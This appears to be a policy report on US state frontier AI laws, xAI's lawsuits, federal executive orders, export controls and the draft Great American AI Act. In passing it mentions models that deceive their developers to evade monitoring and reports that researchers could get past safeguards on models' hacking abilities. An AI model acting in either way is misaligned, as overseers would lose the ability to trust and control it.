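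Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction in March 2026. *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (Brittain, 2026) reports that he found the company had not shown it was likely to succeed. This is the only one of the three cases in which a court has publicly assessed xAI's constitutional claims. The ruling is preliminary, and xAI could still win with better evidence, for instance by showing that a particular disclosure would reveal a particular secret. Several competitors quietly posted their summaries under the law, according to AI CERTs, a certification company.

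### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's law bans a product feature. Owners of websites, apps and software may not let users create realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. The penalty is up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue. Legislators passed the law by 197 votes to 1 after users generated very large numbers of sexualised images with Grok, some of which appeared to show children.

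xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. It did not defend such images, and it had itself begun suing users who made them. It argued that the law was overbroad, meaning that it banned too much lawful speech along with the unlawful kind. The definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh and the breast, so xAI said the law could cover pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear. Its examples, as Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* reports, included an AI image of two politicians, JB Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. xAI also objected that a company could be liable without knowing what a user had made.

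To win on overbreadth, xAI must show that the law's improper applications are substantial compared with its proper ones, which is difficult when most of the images at issue are abusive. Minnesota responded in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) that legislatures are "not powerless to stop the tools" that spread such images.

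xAI's position here also fits awkwardly with its Colorado suit. In Colorado it claimed Grok's answers as its own editorial speech, but in its suits over sexual images it treats the user as the wrongdoer and Grok as a tool that the user misused. A company that claims authorship of its model's output will find it harder to disclaim responsibility for the worst of it.

The Justice Department took part in this case too, but more cautiously, by filing a statement of interest, which lets it give its views without becoming a party. *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department took no side on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry.

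Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law, on July 31 and September 4. Both times, his main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, which suggested to him that the company did not fear immediate harm. He also found that the public interest favoured the state. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, and wrote that the constitutional questions "deserve, and will receive, full consideration".

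xAI appealed, and on October 2 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law until it decides the appeal (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts usually consider a party's chances of winning before they grant such a request, so the order is a mildly encouraging sign for xAI. It doesn't show which of the company's arguments the judges found persuasive.

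### What the suits mean for frontier disclosure laws

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts mostly require developers to publish and report information, so a free speech challenge to them would be about compelled speech. Under *Zauderer* (1985), courts are more lenient towards some compelled statements, provided they are factual and uncontroversial. In that case, the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to mention that clients might owe other costs.

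xAI set out in its Colorado complaint why it thought this leniency should not help states that regulate AI. It said *Zauderer* applies only to misleading advertising, and that a report on bias is neither advertising nor purely factual, because it requires the company to adopt the state's contested idea of discrimination. The first point is doubtful. Among the disclosures that xAI accepted as purely factual were calorie counts and labels showing where meat comes from, and appeals courts upheld both even though nobody needed them to correct a misleading advertisement.

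The second point has less force against SB 53 than it had against Colorado. SB 53 mostly requires a developer to describe its own practices in its own words, and the risks it covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, are less politically divisive than racial equity. The vulnerable part is the summary of catastrophic risk assessments, which requires predictions as well as facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, blocked two of the state's requirements. One made online services assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content, and the other made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. California would have to persuade the court that a developer's risk assessment is about what a dangerous product can do, not which opinions are harmful.

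A third argument from the Colorado complaint fits SB 53 better than it fit Colorado's act. xAI said a state has little reason to compel disclosures when companies and researchers already publish much the same information. Most frontier developers had published safety frameworks before SB 53. California would answer that a company can abandon or quietly ignore a voluntary framework, but the state can fine it for breaking one it has published under the act.

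Confidential incident reports should be the safest of these duties from legal challenge, since they resemble the accident reports that airlines and drug companies have long sent to regulators. xAI challenged Colorado's reports to the attorney general, but those required a company to judge whether its product had discriminated. Reporting that a theft of model weights led to a death involves much less opinion.

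Timing could matter as much as the legal arguments. The New York and Illinois acts are both due to take effect in January, and a developer that waited until December to seek an emergency order against either would face the objection that defeated xAI twice before Judge Frank. The Eighth Circuit's order leaves it unclear how much weight that objection carries on appeal. An easier route would be the one xAI took in Colorado, where the attorney general agreed to stop enforcement before any judge had considered the claims.

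## The White House order against state AI laws

The Justice Department took part in the xAI cases to carry out an executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws through means such as lawsuits, grant conditions and new federal policies. A year later, none of these had displaced a state law, and two had stalled because they depend on a list that the Commerce Department never published.

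### What the order requires

The full text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives the executive branch six main tasks.

| Task | Who must do it | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a task force to sue states | Justice Department | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; known filings in two cases |
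| List "onerous" state AI laws | Commerce Department | March 11 | No sign of a published list |
| Deny some broadband money to listed states | Commerce Department | March 11 | Rules for the money still unfinished in mid-2026 |
| Explain when federal consumer law overrides state rules on AI output | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | March 11 | Proposed July 1, not final |
| Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after the list | Clock not started |
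| Recommend a federal statute | Two White House advisers | None | Published March 20 |

The order exempts state laws on child safety, on data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on a state's own purchase and use of AI, but not laws on frontier developers. The exemptions apply only to the statute that the advisers were to recommend, and don't restrict the Justice Department. The department could therefore support xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban, even though the ban also protects children.

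### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Attorney General's memorandum *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (Department of Justice, 2026) created a unit whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the President's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Its members come from the department's leadership offices, the Solicitor General's office and the Civil Division.

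The unit has no new legal powers. The federal government could already sue states, as it did over Arizona's immigration law, but it must show that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. Conflict with the President's policy is not enough. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them. It also allows any other ground the Attorney General finds. LawAI, a legal research institute, reads this as covering any theory the Justice Department can come up with.

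In Colorado the department used one of those other grounds, equal protection. Harmeet Dhillon, the assistant attorney general for civil rights, objected to laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology", according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That argument doesn't apply to SB 53, which has no rules about discrimination. The Task Force has not challenged SB 53 or the New York and Illinois acts.

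### The list that Commerce did not publish

The Commerce Department was to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws and refer some of them to the Task Force. An agency needs little legal authority to publish its opinion of a state law, and the opinion would not bind the state. The evaluation matters because other parts of the order attach consequences to it.

The list had to include laws that require models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally compel disclosures. The second category could cover SB 53 and its successors, which mostly require disclosures. Two members of Congress, Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, asked for New York's RAISE Act to be included because its reach made the state a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global.

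Two days after the deadline, the law firm Butzel Long's *Department Of Commerce Report On State Artificial Intelligence Laws* (2026) still told companies to watch for the report. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) identified an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts to override state laws, but did not mention a list.

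### Conditions on broadband money

Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme to bring high-speed internet to places without it. After the administration changed the programme's rules, states needed much less of its $42.45 billion to build networks. More than $20 billion was left over, according to *New BEAD* on the telecoms blog POTs and PANs. The order directs Commerce to make states with listed AI laws ineligible for this "non-deployment" money, as far as federal law allows.

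Congress can attach conditions to grants. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court let it withhold 5 percent of highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, because the condition was clear and related to safe travel, and the amount withheld was too small to be coercive. But an agency can impose only the conditions that Congress authorised. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, explains that the order relies on the BEAD statute's provisions on approving state plans and using the money. Those provisions concern broadband, and the states had no notice of a condition about AI when they joined the programme.

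The order anticipates this objection by instructing Commerce to describe how a "fragmented" set of state AI laws threatens broadband networks and the applications that run on them. One observer quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* saw this as an attempt to supply the missing connection to the programme's purpose. The connection is weak, because it is hard to see how a duty to report AI accidents to the state slows the laying of cable in rural California.

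Agencies must also consider whether to require states to promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive other discretionary federal grants. A state that agreed would keep its law, but developers could ignore it for several years. A state with a law like SB 53 could be strongly tempted to agree, since such a law rarely costs the state much to enforce or brings in much money.

### The FTC's proposal on AI output

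The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about companies that manipulate their models' answers for undisclosed ideological reasons. Its theory of preemption has several steps:

1. Users expect an AI system to give accurate answers.
2. A state law requires the developer to change accurate answers, for example to avoid unequal results between groups.
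3. A developer that changes them without telling users deceives those users and breaks federal law.
4. The developer cannot obey both laws, so the state law gives way "to the extent it conflicts" with the federal one.

The third step is the weakest. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the proposal as covering *undisclosed* objectives, so a developer could presumably obey both laws by telling users what it had changed. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objects more broadly that a company doesn't deceive anyone by complying with a consumer protection law. The digital rights group EFF and others argue in a joint comment (2026) that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC the judge of which AI answers are accurate.

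The proposal is guidance and not a rule, so courts would not have to follow it, as Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes. Since 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies, courts have also decided for themselves what statutes mean. They may be especially sceptical here because the President's order had told the agency what its statement "must explain", as Moriarty (2026) recounts in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*.

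*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the FTC's proposed statement centred on Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had repealed before the proposal was published. Comments closed on July 31, and the statement was still a proposal in late November. Even a final version would hardly affect frontier laws. SB 53 does not require particular answers from a model, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has the same aim as the FTC Act.

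### The FCC's part

The order directed the FCC to start a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. This part of the order is aimed most directly at laws like SB 53. The FCC's 90 days to start the proceeding begin only when Commerce publishes its list, so the proceeding can't be overdue before then.

The FCC's authority is also doubtful. It regulates communication by wire and radio, and Congress has not given it power over AI models. It lost a similar dispute over net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. After the agency gave up most of its power to regulate those providers, it tried to stop states from regulating them too. A federal appeals court held in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that an agency without authority to regulate an area cannot preempt state law there, and California's net neutrality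 law later survived an industry challenge.

### The administration's case and its opponents

In Section 1 of the order, the administration argues that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that its AI companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It says that fifty state regimes are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force ideological bias into models, and that others reach beyond state borders.

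Frontier laws are a poor example of most of these problems. The three acts mostly copy one text, and their heaviest duties don't reach start-ups. The administration has a better argument that federal agencies are more competent to assess frontier models. Judging whether a model can break into military networks or help build a weapon takes classified information and specialists, which the National Security Agency (NSA) has and the California Office of Emergency Services mostly lacks. That supports federal testing of frontier models, but the December order doesn't provide for any.

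EPIC's president, Alan Butler, wrote in December 2025 that the President lacks authority "to 'eliminate' state laws or to ban state AI regulation", and the group has contested each federal step since. It has also criticized the White House's March recommendations for Congress as offering little protection.

In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). State attorneys general have been using general consumer law against developers, as in California's suit and the fifteen states' letter to OpenAI, which suggests they think much is missing from current AI law.

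### Would SB 53 survive a constitutional challenge?

No court has considered a Commerce Clause or preemption challenge to a frontier law. After the pork decision, a challenger would have a weak case if it showed only that SB 53 imposes costs in other states. The stronger argument is that SB 53 directly regulates conduct in other states, because its duties, unlike those in the pork law, don't depend on a sale in California. A developer that trained a model in Texas and sold it only to Texans would still have to publish a framework and, if the developer were large enough, follow that framework in Texas.

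The pork decision left room for this argument. Justice Gorsuch distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which struck down an Illinois law on corporate takeovers, as a case about a state regulating deals between people with no connection to it. Justice Kavanaugh suggested in a separate opinion that state laws dictating how other states' producers operate may violate parts of the Constitution besides the Commerce Clause. A challenger could also argue under the *Pike* balancing test that California's rules affect a product sold everywhere, while the safety benefit of published documents is hard to prove.

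California could answer that the Texan developer is hypothetical. The companies that owe the heaviest duties sell to Californians. If a developer without Californian ties did appear, a court could refuse to apply the act to that company and leave the rest of the act in force. New York has largely avoided the problem by limiting where its act applies.

The balancing test favours California too. SB 53 does not discriminate against out-of-state companies, since it falls hardest on California's own, and it lets each developer choose its own safeguards. The grower in *Pike* had to spend about $200,000 to pack a crop worth about $700,000. The same share of $500 million in revenue would be $143 million, and writing a framework and a few reports costs far less. The burden would look heavier if states began to demand different safeguards for the same model, because a developer could no longer satisfy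 them all with one set of documents.

Conflict preemption requires a federal law that SB 53 conflicts with. A challenger could argue that the administration has chosen confidential, voluntary cooperation with developers, and that forced publication interferes with that policy, much as state airbag suits did in *Geier*. But unlike the airbag policy, the President's AI policy does not rest on a statute. Federal export controls do rest on a statute and might forbid a company to publish some technical details, but SB 53 lets developers redact documents to protect national security or comply with federal law. California would probably win under current law, which helps explain why the administration also wants a statute.

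### The June order on pre-release access

If federal law displaced the frontier acts without replacing them, the main federal programme for frontier models would be the one in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order of June 2. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws.

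The June order sets up a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the White House cancelled that draft's signing ceremony hours beforehand, after objections from technology leaders and David Sacks, the President's former AI adviser.

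The 30-day period comes before a model's release to the trusted partners. Press reports described it as a review before public release, but Just Security, a law and policy journal, says this description is mistaken. In theory, a model could stay with the partners and the government indefinitely. The order also states that nothing in its section on model deployment authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

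### Export controls against Anthropic

Ten days later, on June 12, the government stopped a release by other means. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Officials had reportedly heard that researchers could get past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice.

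Mayer Brown, a corporate law firm, found the legal basis novel. Commerce relied partly on a rule about goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but it applied the rule to every foreigner. It also treated remote use of a model as an export. The department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet, without receiving the technology or source code, is not an export. In the letter, Commerce assumed it already had power over remote access, which a pending bill in Congress would grant. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

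Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). By then the dispute over the models was effectively over, because Commerce had exempted some partners from the Mythos restrictions on June 26 and ended the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*).

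### Licensing in practice, and in secret

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. CEO Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration approved a wide release by July 8, and argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer.

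The think tank leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the programme as an involuntary approval regime. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praised the June order for rejecting mandatory licensing but warned that its classified tests could become gatekeeping that favours established companies.

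Developers can legally release a model without a licence, but any that did so after June knew that Commerce could take the model off the market with a private letter. Still, the case for calling this licensing rests mostly on two releases in one summer, and OpenAI described its restricted launch as a short-term step. The public has not seen the document that determines whether the government still expects to approve releases.

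That document is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In an October 30 letter, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*). It withheld the framework itself under exemptions for classified information, material that other statutes keep secret, and privileged internal documents. The privilege exemption looks weak if officials showed the framework to companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large developers had seen it, while open-source developers were largely left out.

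Classifying the test itself makes sense, since a published list of dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that officials could keep the tests secret and still publish a computing or capability threshold, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them. Congress may get the framework before the courts release it. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies and the White House's ties to industry among the subjects the party has promised to investigate.

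### What federal oversight would miss

The federal government can halt the release of a dangerous model, which no state frontier law allows. On most other points it requires less than the state laws do. The June order's test covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons or loss of control. The order does not require developers to publish anything, report accidents or protect whistleblowers, and it sets no penalties for breaking their safety promises. It covers models that a developer is preparing to release, so it would not have applied to the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

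Two other federal efforts could fill part of the gap. The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over recent security incidents, using the same ban on deceptive practices that it hopes will displace state laws. It could act against a company that misled the public about safety, but it would have more trouble with a careless one that had made no promises. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the President created a "Super Intelligence Force" in October under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, so its findings are due around the end of January 2027.

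## Bills in Congress to override state AI laws

Only Congress can displace state AI laws outright. Its members have proposed several ways to do so since 2025, but none has become law. The first proposal would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years without replacing it with federal rules. Later proposals paired a narrower ban with federal duties for developers.

### The ten-year moratorium

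The moratorium began as a section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. The House version barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". It exempted generally applicable laws and laws that made AI easier to build or use. Had it become law, California, New York and Illinois could not have enforced their later frontier AI laws until July 2035.

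Republicans put the moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill because most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, while a budget bill can pass by simple majority through a procedure called reconciliation. The provisions of such a bill must be mainly about federal money. A ban on state regulation isn't, so senators rewrote it as a condition on broadband funds. Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort, then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Blackburn abandoned the deal within days. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

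That margin overstates the opposition to preemption. The Center for American Progress attributes the result to how Republicans drafted the measure to fit the reconciliation rules. Cruz promised to bring the idea back and included it in a legislative framework he published that September.

In *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership*, Longe and Barkley (2025), who support preemption, counted 260 state legislators and 40 attorneys general against the moratorium and accused them of "protecting turf". Some of these officials probably were, but the moratorium also gave them nothing in exchange for the laws they would lose.

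### The 2025 defence bill and the White House framework

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, so lawmakers often try to attach unrelated measures to it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that in November 2025 Republicans were circulating language to block enforcement of state AI laws and hoped to attach it to that bill. President Trump wrote the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

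Officials from both parties objected. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, called preemption without a federal standard "legislative malpractice" (Whitford 2025, *Year-end AI law preemption push faces bipartisan opposition from states*). The Republican governors of Florida and Arkansas, Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders, had also opposed overriding state AI laws. Ruth Whittaker of the centre-left think tank Third Way called preemption the Republican Party's biggest internal divide on technology. She pointed out in *Tech Policy 2026 Look Ahead* that Republican states were passing their own technology rules, which many of their members of Congress did not want to override.

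On December 3 Steve Scalise, the House's second-ranking Republican, conceded that the ban on state AI laws was unlikely to make it into the defense bill but said it could resurface elsewhere (Grande, 2025, *State AI Law Ban Cut From Defense Bill As Fight Continues*). The final text left the ban out, MeriTalk reported. The next morning Trump announced an executive order to create "one rulebook", according to StateScoop, and he signed it that week.

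On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that the order had called for. An op-ed on ArcaMax quotes its main recommendation, that Congress should set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The effect of such a law would depend largely on who decides which burdens are undue. A developer could argue that an outside audit is an undue burden, and Illinois could reply that an audit costs very little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

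In 2026, Blackburn drafted her own national bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. The text published by her office would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Many technology companies would dislike these terms.

### The Great American AI Act

The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that its sponsors released for comment on June 4, 2026, before formally introducing it. It came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined by two more members from each party. Trahan has said that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to support a bill.

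The draft would bar states and cities from passing or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years after enactment. Development means what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training goals, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI. The draft also preserves generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, such as suits over defective products. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, gives civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy as examples of general laws that would survive. It lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", and says the draft would preempt California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of the state's SB 942, on watermarks for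 AI-generated media. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no distinction in the bill itself between federalized and preempted laws. States could not enforce either group, and xAI would get the relief from AB 2013 that a judge refused it in March.

The override may reach more state laws than the sponsors list. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, notes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that no earlier preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as how legislators worded it. In the slaughterhouse case, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses about how to operate.

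Suppose a state banned companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm. A company would have trouble arguing that the law regulates development if it could comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, but its argument would be much stronger if it could comply only by retraining the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly block parts of Texas's AI act and Colorado's 2026 replacement law, and might block child-safety laws such as Idaho's.

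The ban also covers more developers than the federal duties do. It applies to laws about any AI model, while the duties apply only to frontier models, which the draft defines by a threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that trained a powerful model with 9 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duties under these sections, and no state could impose development rules on it. According to Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, some of 2026's strongest models may fall below the threshold.

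### What the draft would require of developers

Most of the bill's duties come from California's SB 53. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office lists the same kinds of safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports, with California's 15-day deadline and its $500 million revenue threshold for the heaviest duties.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies several differences between the federal draft and California's SB 53. The draft exempts developers with revenue of $50 million or less, so they would owe no reports even if they trained a frontier model. In one respect it covers more incidents than SB 53, because an incident can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face. But the draft drops SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring,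 a warning sign that may come before any visible damage.

The bill's larger change is that a large developer would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to audit it within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditors would see unredacted documents and check whether the developer had followed its framework. They would also judge whether the framework was good enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which Illinois's auditors don't have to do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would license the auditors and could order an extra audit after an incident.

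Licensing addresses a weakness in Illinois's law. Bullock argues that auditors whom developers choose and pay will compete to be the least troublesome, and Illinois has no explicit power to write rules against this. CAISI could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licences. But the draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, so the main penalty for carelessness would be losing their licence.

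It is less clear what happens when an auditor finds a developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but Bullock doubts that it could penalise one that cooperated fully and then ignored the findings. He recommends writing an enforcement power into the bill, and Trahan's office has signalled that it may add one.

The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for the quality of frameworks and reports. xAI satisfies SB 53 with a framework that Bullock calls "barebones", and California has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, up from about $15 million now.

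The US attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce these duties with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. They could also ask a court to order a developer to comply, a remedy SB 53 doesn't give California. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and audits, including those from developers based in other states.

### When the three years end

Preemption would lapse three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the framework, reporting and audit duties would lapse at the same time. If the bill became law at the end of January 2027, the first audits would be due by January 2028, and both preemption and the duties would expire in January 2030, after only four or five rounds of audits.

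The draft would suspend state laws without repealing them, so SB 53 and its counterparts could presumably take effect again in 2030. By then they would be more than three years out of date, because the states could not have replaced them in the meantime. Trahan's office says the expiry date would force Congress to "remain engaged".

If Congress let the deadline pass, developers would face state laws again and safety advocates would lose the federal audits. The prospect of these losses might produce a better second law. But Congress could also renew the ban and let the duties expire, which would amount to a moratorium. Bullock worries that Congress will instead keep renewing a framework designed for the models of 2026.

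### What would survive of the state laws and the OpenAI suit

| State measure | Likely position for three years | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act safety frameworks | Suspended | A similar framework that auditors assess |
| State incident reports | Suspended, at least for models in development | Reports to CAISI, with no injury needed |
| RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline | Probably suspended | 15 days |
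| New York's power to write frontier rules | Mostly suspended | Commerce Department rules |
| New York and Illinois registration | Probably suspended | None |
| Illinois's yearly audit | Suspended | Licensed audits every six months |
| SB 53's whistleblower chapter | Disputed | Protection for reporting breaches of federal AI law |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Mostly survives | State power to enforce the federal duties |

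The draft less clearly preempts SB 53's transparency reports than its frameworks. A developer publishes the report when it releases a model, and the draft lets states regulate distribution. But much of a large developer's report summarises risk assessments that it carried out before release. The sponsors intend the draft to replace this duty, and a court would probably find that it does.

California could defend the whistleblower chapter as employment law. If that defense failed, an engineer who warned the state about a dangerous but legal training run could lose protection, because the federal section covers only people who report violations of federal law. California's older whistleblower statute would remain, but it mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. Trahan's office may revise this part too.

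Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI is safer from preemption, because the draft expressly preserves general laws and its phrase "specifically regulating" is much narrower than "relating to," the phrase in the airline statute in *Morales*.

The draft would leave two parts of the suit open to challenge. Bonta might be unable to base a claim of "unlawful" business practices on violations of SB 53 once the state could no longer enforce that act. OpenAI could also object that a court order on its testing regulates development. Bonta would have the stronger argument on that point, since nuisance is an old common-law claim and the draft preserves common-law remedies, but OpenAI could use the objection to seek a narrower order.

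### The case for one national rule

Developers and their investors most often cite cost as the reason to override state AI laws. OpenAI has warned California about a patchwork of state rules, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in AI start-ups, has pressed Congress for a national framework. The cost argument is most persuasive when applied to training. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs whose pork will be sold in California, but laboratories cannot afford 50 versions of a training run that takes months, according to an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation. A single state's rule about training would therefore shape the model that everyone uses.

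The three frontier laws don't yet impose conflicting rules on training methods, because they leave those methods to the developer. A Carnegie Endowment history of preemption (2025) found that Congress has seldom acted merely because state laws differed. The market also had to be truly national, with economies of scale that outweighed the benefits of local choice. Frontier AI probably meets that test, so Congress would have a good reason to act if one state required a training method that another prohibited. It has less reason to act before any state has tried to impose such a rule.

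A second argument is about competence. Bullock opposes the June draft as written but thinks the federal government must build regulatory expertise now, because it could not do so within months of a crisis. Federal agencies have far more money and staff than any state, and they have access to classified information.

Congress could create that expertise without blocking state laws by setting minimum federal standards. Trahan's office compares the draft's shared enforcement to the Clean Air Act, but that act generally lets states set stricter limits on factory pollution. Federal expertise also depends on who runs the agency. Bullock notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has been sceptical of AI safety concerns, so CAISI might make little use of any new powers.

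Obernolte and Trahan stress that AI's effects cross state lines. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote when they released the draft. Texans have no vote on California's SB 53, yet its rules affect the models they use. This is a real objection to letting California set national policy. But as an argument about safety, the point about state lines supports a federal floor at least as well as a ceiling, because a floor would protect people in every state without weakening anyone's existing protection.

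### The case against

Safety groups object that preemption usually offers too little in return. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the June draft for taking catastrophic risk seriously but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The moratorium clearly fails that test. The June draft passes it for the frontier laws, since its audits are more demanding than any state's. It fails for AB 2013 and possibly for child-safety laws, which it might block without offering substitutes. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* is more favourable to the draft, because the draft leaves most rules on deployment and consumer products to the states.

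Bullock thinks an amendment could resolve much of this dispute. He expects that most AI safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the three frontier laws. Some commentators already read the bill that way, and the sponsors could make it clear by naming those laws in the text.

Opponents also fear losing enforcers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake". The sponsors can reasonably answer that 50 state attorneys general could enforce the federal duties if Washington did not. But although an attorney general could sue over a missing framework, they could not enforce a new state rule against a risk Congress had overlooked.

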